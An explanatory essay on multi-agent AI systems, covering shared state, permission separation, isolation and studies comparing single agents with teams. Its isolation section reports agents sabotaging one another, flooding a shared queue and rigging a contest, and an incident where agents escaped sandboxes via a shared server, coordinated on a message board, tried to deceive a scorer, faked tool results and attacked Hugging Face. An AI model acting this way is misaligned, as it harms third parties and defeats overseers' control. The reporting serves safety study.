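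More evidence supports shared state, which means keeping the facts that several agents depend on in one place. Heng tested it with a planner, an executor and a verifier that were allowed 20 commands between them. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, typically using about three times as many commands as allowed. Showing the agents a live count barely helped, as they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. When the program that carried out the commands kept the count itself and refused the 21st, the team never exceeded the limit and made as much progress on the task as before. Dividing the 20 commands among the agents in advance also worked, but then one agent could not use another's spare commands.

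Agents that share a limit on commands can exceed it even when each one reads the remaining count correctly. If ten commands remain, two agents can each see the ten and decide to run six. Either plan would fit within the limit alone, but together they use twelve commands. One component has to control the limit and be able to refuse requests, which an orchestrator that only reads the other agents' summaries cannot do reliably.

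Shared records also help when something changes after an agent has finished with it. In a set of customer service tasks for a telephone company, Heng reversed a change the agent had already made, without notifying the agent. When a program checked actions only as the agent took them, the agent treated the job as done and scored 0.07 out of 1. When a program tracked the change and alerted the agent to the reversal, the agent made the change again in all 15 trials and scored 1.00. Heng's more general system did no better where ordinary software already tracked the relevant facts.

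Sharing everything would bring back the problem of long inputs, but it may not be necessary. In a simulation without language models, Heng's program searched for pairs of situations that looked the same but called for different actions, and added information to tell them apart. It shared about 3.5 of 12 available fields, at 28% of the cost of sharing them all, and accepted no invalid actions. The method requires someone to write down the possible situations and rules in advance, which is much easier for a budget than for the meaning of a footnote.

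Giving agents access to the original sources had the largest effect in Pitre and colleagues' debates. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither increasing the number of agents from three to seven nor giving them explicit roles changed the failure rate significantly. In Heng's test with the hidden event, a tool that could open any entry in the log raised the score to 40 out of 40, while a similar tool that could not open the missing entry left it at 13. The recipient of a handoff therefore needs access to a source that contains the missing fact. The analyst in the bus report would need only read access to the pages that the researcher cites.

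Agents can also pass on their doubts, but a confidence score is a poor way to do it. Pitre and colleagues found that agents grew more confident during a debate even when their answers were wrong. GPT-6 Sol did better in Heng's test, where its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to about 0.4 when the last event was hidden. But even when a score reflects real doubt, the next agent cannot tell from it what is missing. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal cases, an agent said at the start of its reply that it had only one email, and listed the documents it lacked. Such notes give the recipient something specific to follow up, though none of these studies measured how much the notes reduce errors. If the researcher had written "price from the main table, footnotes not checked", the analyst would have known to ask about the footnotes.

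## Isolation and what agents still share

A wrong bus price does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent with permission to act can do harm directly, by deleting a file, paying the wrong supplier or sending a confidential document to a stranger. Narrow permissions protect against this kind of damage better than narrow roles protect against wrong answers, because they work even if nobody notices the mistake. For example, an agent that can only read files cannot delete one, even if it misunderstands its task.

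Separation also helps when an agent crashes. If the analyst stops halfway through the bus report, a program can restart it from the same notes without interrupting the researcher or the writer. Restarting is safe for agents that only read and calculate, but an agent that crashes after paying an invoice and before recording the payment may pay it again.

### The worst case with and without separation

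Suppose the council has chosen its buses and wants agents to handle the purchase, which requires four permissions. The table gives an invented figure for the most damage an agent could do with each permission alone.

| Permission | Most damage |
|---|---|
| Read the council's files | £0 |
| Edit and delete files | £20,000 |
| Send email in the council's name | £80,000 |
| Pay suppliers | £200,000 |

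One agent with all four permissions could do £300,000 of damage. If four agents have one permission each and one of them goes wrong, the council loses at most £200,000. It loses nothing if that agent is the reader, which can't send what it reads. Some damage requires two permissions. An agent with all four could email one bidder's confidential prices to another bidder, but none of the four narrow agents can both read the prices and send them.

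The average loss may not change, however. Suppose every agent, whatever its permissions, has an independent 1% chance of causing all the damage listed in the table that those permissions allow. The council then loses £3,000 on average under either design, because 1% of £300,000 equals the sum of 1% of each smaller loss. With separate agents, the chance of losing something rises from 1% to about 3%, but the chance of losing the full £300,000 falls from one in a hundred to one in a million. A council that could absorb a loss of £20,000 but not one of £300,000 should prefer separate agents. To reduce the average loss, it has to make agents go wrong less often or give them less power. Capping payments at £50,000, for example, would take £150,000 off the worst case for a single agent too.

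If the reader can give the other three agents instructions, as an orchestrator would, and they always obey, it can cause the full £300,000 of damage with only one permission of its own. The chance of losing everything goes back up to 1%, and the average loss nearly doubles, to £5,970. This is worse than giving all four permissions to one agent, because the other three can still go wrong by themselves. To keep the benefit of separate permissions, the agents that act must check their instructions against something the reader cannot change, such as an order signed by a council officer.

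### One codebase and eighty agents

Agents with separate permissions may still depend on the same code, machines, queues and network. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested several of these shared resources. In one, teams of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), but they all shared a forum and a single store of code. To alter the game, an agent proposed a change, which had to be merged into the main version. If two agents altered the same part of a file, their proposals could conflict.

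Teams of 80 agents built on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes, about one per agent per hour. They merged few of these changes. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share merged fell steeply as the teams grew.

Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but they did so by hardly working together. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, and found that the median agent for these models wrote nearly all of it alone. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

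Agents that work in separate files avoid conflicts, but the files still have to work together as one game. All the games in the experiment were bad, with incomprehensible controls and a pace unsuited to human players. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste, so the experiment does not show whether working in separate files made the games worse. A high merge rate shows that the changes were compatible but does not establish whether they improved the games. Assigning the agents roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

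### A queue that everyone checks

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

A simple model shows why an agent might do this. If ten agents each send one request a second to a system that fills each free place at random from the waiting requests, each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, its share rises to 77%. If all ten do so, each gets a tenth again, but the system handles 30 times the traffic. Copies of one model are especially likely to reach this point because they tend to choose the same tactic.

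Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system would have accepted from an orderly queue, so it is hard to tell how much work the flood prevented. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum to agree on rules, but says that success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A program that limited each agent's requests, like the one that refused the 21st command in Heng's experiment, would not need the agents to cooperate.

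### Three agents with incompatible goals

Agents sometimes conflict over what to do with a shared resource rather than how much of it each gets. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model a machine each and told them to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran the test 120 times for each model and observed each run for four hours.

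Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own as someone else's.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict was unresolved when time ran out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved.

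In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before reversing what it had done and making a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner. On a server that customers were using, a lockout could cause an outage before the agents made a truce.

How the agents end a conflict also matters. In many of the successful runs, they removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest to find which language ran fastest. In one, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. That ended the conflict, but a person should probably have chosen the language.

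### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and its own sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be sealed off from the other sandboxes and the internet. But the agents installed software from the same internal server, and some of them found they could use that server to leave messages for one another.

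*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

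The agents seem to have wanted to pass their test, but many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had found a way to work out the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they looked for ways to deceive it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

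Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
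| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI (2026) initially said in July that the models were looking for test solutions. The later analysis suggests that this was the main aim of only about 30% of the agents, while about 60% mainly tried to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators did not check in detail the aims assigned to the agents, and the two aims were often hard to tell apart.

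The evidence as a whole is also weaker because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They used it because they had only six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They saw no sign that its reports were deliberately false, but they could not rule this out. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

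### How much the other agents mattered

Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack. Participation climbed quickly after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI describes another agent that paused because it thought the action was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. The second agent had no authority to give permission, but it gained the first agent's powers because the first obeyed it, as the reader did with the other agents in the council example.

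Some agents helped the others by running experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, sometimes under pressure from agents assigned to recruit volunteers. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

Agents could also restrain each other. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and did not send the email after another agent objected. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI found that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person, and at most six transcripts in which an agent considered it.

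The 90% figure probably overstates how persuasive the group was. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. These agents may have been easier to influence because the others were justifying what they were already trying to do. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that ever used the board, about 58% joined the attack, though some had stopped running before it began. Nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

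One agent found working passwords and shared them on the board. The next day the same agent found a way to read protected files, and a second agent reproduced the method and posted it there. Hundreds of other agents could then build on both discoveries without having to make either themselves.

### Which monitoring was on

OpenAI has monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these evaluations. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure everything the models could do. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this test is generous because the company had by then improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

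Ordinary security monitoring was on, and it worked several times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared software server, much as the requests had flooded Anthropic's job queue. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day.

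After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the attack. Hugging Face had already detected and publicly disclosed the intrusion. Better detection would therefore have helped only if someone had also understood the alerts and been ready to stop the test.

Restarting agents did not remove the problem either. When a sandbox reset, its agent lost its recent memory, but the messages on the board remained. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Separate agents are easy to restart, but restarting them does little good if the fault is in something they share.

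### Is this only badly enforced isolation?

A supporter of narrow agents could reply that these cases show the effects of badly enforced isolation and are not evidence against dividing work. The OpenAI incident partly supports this reply. Each agent had a whole task of its own, rather than a narrow role in a shared task, and should never have had contact with the others. Many of them had used the same password for the software server by design, and they later exploited previously unknown flaws in that server. OpenAI has responded with tighter sandboxes and stricter limits on network access, and its technical report calls least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its job requires, "as vital as ever".

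But the message board did not depend on those flaws. When agents first built one in May, they used the password that OpenAI had given them. In July they needed little more than permission to install software, which their work required. Someone who checked each agent's permissions separately could have found them all reasonable. The weakness was that one agent could write where another could read, and any shared service may allow this. Anderson describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where separate test runs of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories.

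Isolation also doesn't address why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. When it repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. Reducing that tendency and isolating the models are separate protections, and the July evaluation was weak on both.

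Having many agents also makes barriers harder to maintain. Suppose each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way through a barrier. With 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find it. If there is a second barrier with the same odds and the agents share nothing, a single agent has to get through both, and the chance that any of them does is only 0.12%. If they share what they find, one agent can solve the first barrier and another the second, and the chance rises to 49%. A single agent that made 1,200 attempts and remembered the results would be just as dangerous, but agents running in parallel can make that many attempts faster. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal. The calculation suggests that stopping agents from sharing discoveries is just as important.

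The reply also works for the job queue if isolation includes giving each agent a fixed share of the bandwidth. The system allowed every request there, so no agent had broken a rule, and the fault was a missing limit. But fixed shares prevent one agent from using capacity that another leaves idle, as dividing the commands in advance did in Heng's test.

Isolation works less well for the game and the shared server. If each of the eighty agents had a private copy of the code, they would never conflict, but they would produce eighty different games. On the server, tighter permissions could have stopped the agents from disabling one another's accounts. Separate copies of the program would have let all three agents finish, but somebody would still have had to decide which version to use.

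## One agent against several team structures

The experiments above mostly tested one part of a system, such as a handoff, a vote or a shared server. To learn whether dividing the work reduces errors overall, researchers have to give a single agent and teams the same tasks, the same tools and about the same amount of computation. The largest study of this kind is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which Kim and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. It includes the mixed-model teams described earlier, but in its main experiments every agent in a team ran on the same model.

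The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step combines their outputs.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, three agents discuss the task for three rounds and settle on an answer without an orchestrator.
- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send one another some messages.

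The main tests used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Not every model was run on every test, and the study covers 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. The table shows average success rates. Whole numbers are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
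|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| Office software | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |

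The results range from a relative gain of 80.8%, for centralized teams on financial analysis, to a relative loss of 70.0%, for independent teams on planning. Averaged over all the teams and task sets, the change was −0.3%. This average is a poor guide to any particular task. It would be about −15% without the financial tasks and about +10% without the planning tasks.

One planning task was to craft a wall from diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could see the inventory. Each crafting step also changes the materials available for the next, so the agents could not usefully work at the same time.

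In financial analysis, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then looked at company filings, and used up its remaining turns without researching the merger broadly enough. In a centralized team, one agent followed the news and regulators, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The three could work in parallel, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

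The teams may have had more computation than the single agents. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the systems on total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralized teams took 27.7. The paper's figures for success per thousand tokens also imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. The two token counts may differ because one includes messages that the other leaves out. If the teams did have more computation, their average gain of zero is a worse result than it would be with equal computation.

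### The figure of 17.2

The study is best known for its claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams limit this to 4.4 times. In a January 2026 post about the study on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. VentureBeat reported the 17.2 figure as a comparison with a single agent. A reader could easily conclude that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers.

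A team could not have failed 17.2 times as often as the single agent. The single agent already failed 53.4% of its tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The 17.2 figure is estimated from the tokens in the agents' traces, not from a count of wrong answers. An early description of the study's measures defined error amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, which probably added to the confusion. The revised paper separates the two measures.

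The failure ratios are easy to calculate from the paper's success rates.

| Structure | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Estimate from traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent teams therefore failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other team structures failed about as often as the single agent. Kim and colleagues' own ratios for failed tasks are slightly higher, at 1.1 to 1.3. The single-agent success rate in this table matches the average of the first four of the six task sets. Averaging over all six gives failure ratios of about 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralized ones.

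The estimate from traces is also a poor guide to which teams fail. It ranks decentralized teams second worst, although they failed least often. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to success. The amplification estimate had no clear effect after accounting for the other factors (p = 0.658, where significance usually requires a value below 0.05). The paper also separately measured the rate of factual errors, which was only 4.6% higher for independent teams than for a single agent. For the other three structures, it was on average 22.7% lower than for a single agent.

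Even the 18% increase in failures needs careful interpretation, because nothing in the design could cancel a mistake. Kim and colleagues deliberately gave independent teams no vote, no checker and no messages, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. The result is therefore not evidence against independent agents whose answers a program compares, as in Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle. Researchers can measure how far a mistake spreads by planting one and tracking it, as Yu and colleagues did.

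### What the orchestrator caught

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. An agent may contradict itself, let small numerical mistakes build up until a figure is more than 5% off, or leave out something established earlier. The fourth kind, coordination failure, can happen only in a team and includes misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the facts.

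| Kind of error | Before coordination | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | not given |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | not given |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

The orchestrator helped most with omitted context. The reported 66.8% reduction is measured from the top of the baseline range; measured from the bottom, it is 47%. An orchestrator that reads several workers' results can notice when one omits something another mentions. Numerical drift fell by less, between 12% and 24%. An orchestrator may not spot a slightly wrong figure unless it repeats the calculation.

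Coordination failures were rare in centralized teams but common in hybrid ones, where workers received instructions from the orchestrator and messages from one another. Hybrid teams also had more numerical drift, because rounding errors spread between agents. Letting workers in an orchestrated team message one another created errors without raising the team's success rate.

Centralized teams made fewer errors of three kinds but succeeded no more often than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to coordination using up tokens that the agents needed for the work. An agent can fail by running out of turns without saying anything false. In financial analysis, the teams had enough tokens left after coordinating, and the structured figures were easier to check. Factual errors fell by 31.4% there, the largest reduction on any task set.

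### When a single agent is already good

When agents are already reliable, a checker has fewer mistakes to repair, but coordinating them takes just as much work. In a regression by Kim and colleagues, adding agents helped less as the single agent's success rate rose, and stopped helping once that rate reached about 45%.

The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The basic analysis gives p = 0.004, but it treats the 260 combinations as independent when they come from only six sets of tasks. Accounting for this grouping raises the p-value to 0.105. Separately, correcting the original p-value for testing 19 terms raises it to 0.084. Neither corrected value is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The coefficient also shrank from −0.408 in an earlier abstract by Kim and colleagues to −0.236 in the revision.

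The paper nevertheless calls the threshold its most robust finding. The term that passes both corrections is instead the single agent's success rate by itself. It shows that, as expected, systems in general do better on tasks where a single agent succeeds more often, but it does not show that teams stop helping.

Kim and colleagues also report that the threshold held in 94% of cases on the software repair and command-line tasks. The rule fits their published scores if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. Against the average team, the single agent won all nine cases where it had scored 45% or more and lost six of the nine where it had scored less.

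That pattern supports the idea, but chance would produce some of it. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so good luck makes a single agent more likely both to score above the threshold and to beat the teams, and bad luck makes both less likely.

The 45% threshold does not fit every set of tasks either. Single agents completed 62.9% of the office tasks, yet decentralized teams did slightly better. On command-line work, single agents completed only 34.4% of tasks, and three of the four team structures did worse. A low single-agent success rate leaves room for improvement, but a team also needs work that its members can do separately.

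### Splitting one tax decision more finely

Kim and colleagues varied how agents communicated. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, the August 2026 pilot study of value-added tax, kept communication fixed and varied how narrow the agents were. Each of its 40 invented cases required five decisions: how to classify the goods, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the sale is exempt, and whether the seller or the customer must account for the tax.

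All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In one system, a single agent made every decision without an orchestrator. In the other four, the orchestrator was an ordinary program that assigned decisions to one, two, three or five workers and checked the format of their replies. The study ran every case five times on each system.

| System | Correct | Failures relative to the single agent | Tokens per case |
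|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 1.00 | 11,899 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 1.14 | 11,317 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 0.69 | 14,590 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 0.69 | 13,591 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 0.94 | 15,845 |

The best systems divided the work a little, but not as far as possible. Narrower roles led to fewer mistakes in the early steps but more when the workers' results were combined. The study recorded the first wrong decision in each failed run. Of the single agent's 49 failures, 30 began with the choice of country. With two workers, no failures began there. With five, 39 of the 46 failures began at the last decision, where one worker had to combine four records that it had not produced.

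The best way to divide the work also depended on the type of sale. The one-worker system did best on domestic sales, at 96%. On sales between businesses in different countries, three workers got 92% right and five got only 62%. Each type of sale had just ten cases, so the exact figures are unreliable.

None of the study's four main comparisons was significant after correction. The advantage of two workers over five was 6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 12.5. The study estimates that confirming effects of the size it found would take about 90 cases.

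A second set of tests measured containment directly by deliberately causing failures. Nearly every system recovered when a worker timed out or a shared tool failed briefly. The one-worker system improved from 72% to 88% after a timeout. It used nearly three times as many tokens, because restarting gave it fresh attempts at the whole case and the program rejected those that failed its checks.

False information did far more damage. The study replaced one decision with a wrong one that had the correct format and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 40.5% with one worker, from 83.0% to 34.5% with two or three, and from 77.0% to 31.0% with five. The format checks accepted most of these runs. In about 78% of cases, a later repair replaced the false record, but the replacement could also be wrong, and other workers had often already used the false record.

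The single agent fell only to 56.0%, but the comparison favours it because the study inserted the false decision after the agent had written its whole answer, when it could no longer build on the error. The orchestrated systems all received the false record in the same way, and the divided ones lost the most. The handoffs that let a worker restart safely also gave the next worker a reason to trust what it received.

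*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) found the same resilience to an agent that breaks down. Its agents have no assigned jobs and publish messages in a shared store, from which each reads only a limited amount. Seven working agents answered 19.4% of a set of web research questions correctly, and adding an eighth that failed at every step left the score unchanged. The eighth agent only returned error messages and published nothing, so the others received no false claims from it.

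### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Some tasks have almost no handoffs that could go wrong. One is the search for security flaws described earlier, in which Anthropic compared 45 coordinating agents with separate agents that searched assigned parts of the code. The search covered 15 open-source projects, and another agent judged whether each of the coordinating group's findings was real and new.

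With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating group used fewer tokens per flaw than the separate agents, mostly because it was free to search outside the core code. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 102,000 per flaw), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). Roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core code, where the separate agents had no instructions to look. Anthropic considers the tokens per flaw comparable when counting only the core code.

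The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. The group's members had built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which probably helped them find more of those kinds but did not make the search complete. Anyone who wants to miss few flaws has good reason to use both methods.

The choice of model also made a large difference. A coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic also points out that when one agent misses a flaw, it does not undermine the other agents' searches. The comparison counts missed flaws and gives little evidence about errors that spread from one agent to another, which were the main danger in the tax study.

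### Comparisons at equal computation

Teams often use more computation than the single agents they beat. The tax study cites a 2025 internal test at Anthropic in which a research system with an orchestrator outscored a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% but used many more tokens. The single agent might have closed part of that gap if it had used as many tokens.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with several kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. They gave the single agents and the teams the same budget of thinking tokens, and used Qwen3, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Gemini 2.5. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela conclude that many reported advantages of teams on such questions come from computation that wasn't counted and from differences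 in how well models use their context.

They argue from the data processing inequality that a single agent has the advantage if it makes perfect use of its context. They predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly or when the team gets more computation.

The tax study made a similar check by giving its single agent a longer prompt, with worked examples and space for notes. This increased the agent's token use by 11%, to within a tenth of the two-worker system's, but raised its accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.5%. The two-worker system was still 6.5 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 2.5 points in the single agent's favour to 16.5 points in the team's, so the study could not rule out that token use explained the whole difference. The small gain does suggest that the shorter prompt was not why the single agent did worse.

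Even with equal computation, a comparison is unfair if one system has better information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* held information fixed but let computation vary with team structure. It compared five structures, all running on Claude Opus 4.6 without web search, on forecasting the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two structures remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed modest differences, but its results don't support the idea that team structure has a large effect on every kind of task.

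### What newer models might change

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, and it is not obvious whether that favors single agents or teams. If the 45% threshold is roughly right, teams should become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as single agents improve. The break-even condition for handoffs implies the same, because the better the single agent is, the less information a team can lose and still match it. But people also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time. Yubin Kim, the study's lead author, told VentureBeat that teams would remain valuable for work that divides naturally, however capable the models become.

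Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research, with mixed results.

| Model | One agent | Independent team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

All three models had the same score on a general index of ability, but the two Gemini models gained about 40% from the best team and GPT-5.2 gained only 7%. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will gain from a team. For the Gemini models, even an independent team beat the single agent, unlike in the main results.

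The study's formula for choosing a structure also did badly on the three newer models. It had correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations in the original data, but for each newer model it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, and another structure did better. A developer who relies on the formula for a new model could choose the wrong structure.

The number of agents worth having may also change. Kim and colleagues argue that with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little computation to reason well. In their tests of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. The system with the shared message store, running the small model Qwen3.5-9B, kept improving up to 128 agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*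 attributes earlier failures to scale to agents reading everything the others wrote. Limiting what each agent reads may therefore matter more than limiting the number of agents.

Better models may not correct one another more often. *Position* (2026), which argues that the pattern of interaction matters more than model size, reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to capable models giving more persuasive reasons for their answers. In Anthropic's experiment with private facts, however, groups of Mythos 5 agents did far better than groups of other models.

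## Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

Supporters of narrow agents also expect faults to be easier to trace and repair, because every handoff leaves a record. Researchers test this with a task called failure attribution. Given the trace of a failed run, the task is to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task and published a dataset for it. They define the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

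### A wrong price in four steps

Suppose a manufacturer's page lists an electric bus at £348,500 and, in a footnote, prices its battery separately at £96,000. Running the bus for twelve years costs £120,000, so the true total is £564,500. Buying and running a diesel bus for the same period costs £510,000. The table shows the price as it passes through the four agents that write the council's report.

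| Step | Agent | Output | If only this agent's mistake is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Notes the price as £348,500 | The total is about £565,000, and diesel is cheaper |
| 2 | Analyst | Rounds the price to £350,000 and gets a total of £470,000 | The total is £468,500, and electric still looks cheaper |
| 3 | Writer | Concludes that each electric bus saves about £40,000 | No mistake to correct |
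| 4 | Editor | Tidies the prose and sends the report | No mistake to correct |

A council officer who doubts the conclusion will find the false sentence in the writer's text, but the writer reported the table accurately. One step earlier, she will find that the analyst's figure of £350,000 appears nowhere in the notes. This discrepancy is real, but undoing the rounding would raise the false saving to £41,500, so the analyst's step fails the test and only the researcher's passes.

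A record of sources at each handoff would shorten the search. The writer's saving would link to a row of the table, the analyst's £350,000 to a line of the notes with the remark "rounded to the nearest £5,000", and the researcher's £348,500 to the manufacturer's page. The officer could trace the conclusion back to the page in three steps and see that the rounding was harmless. But the record would not show that the battery was missing, so she would still have to read the page, including the footnote.

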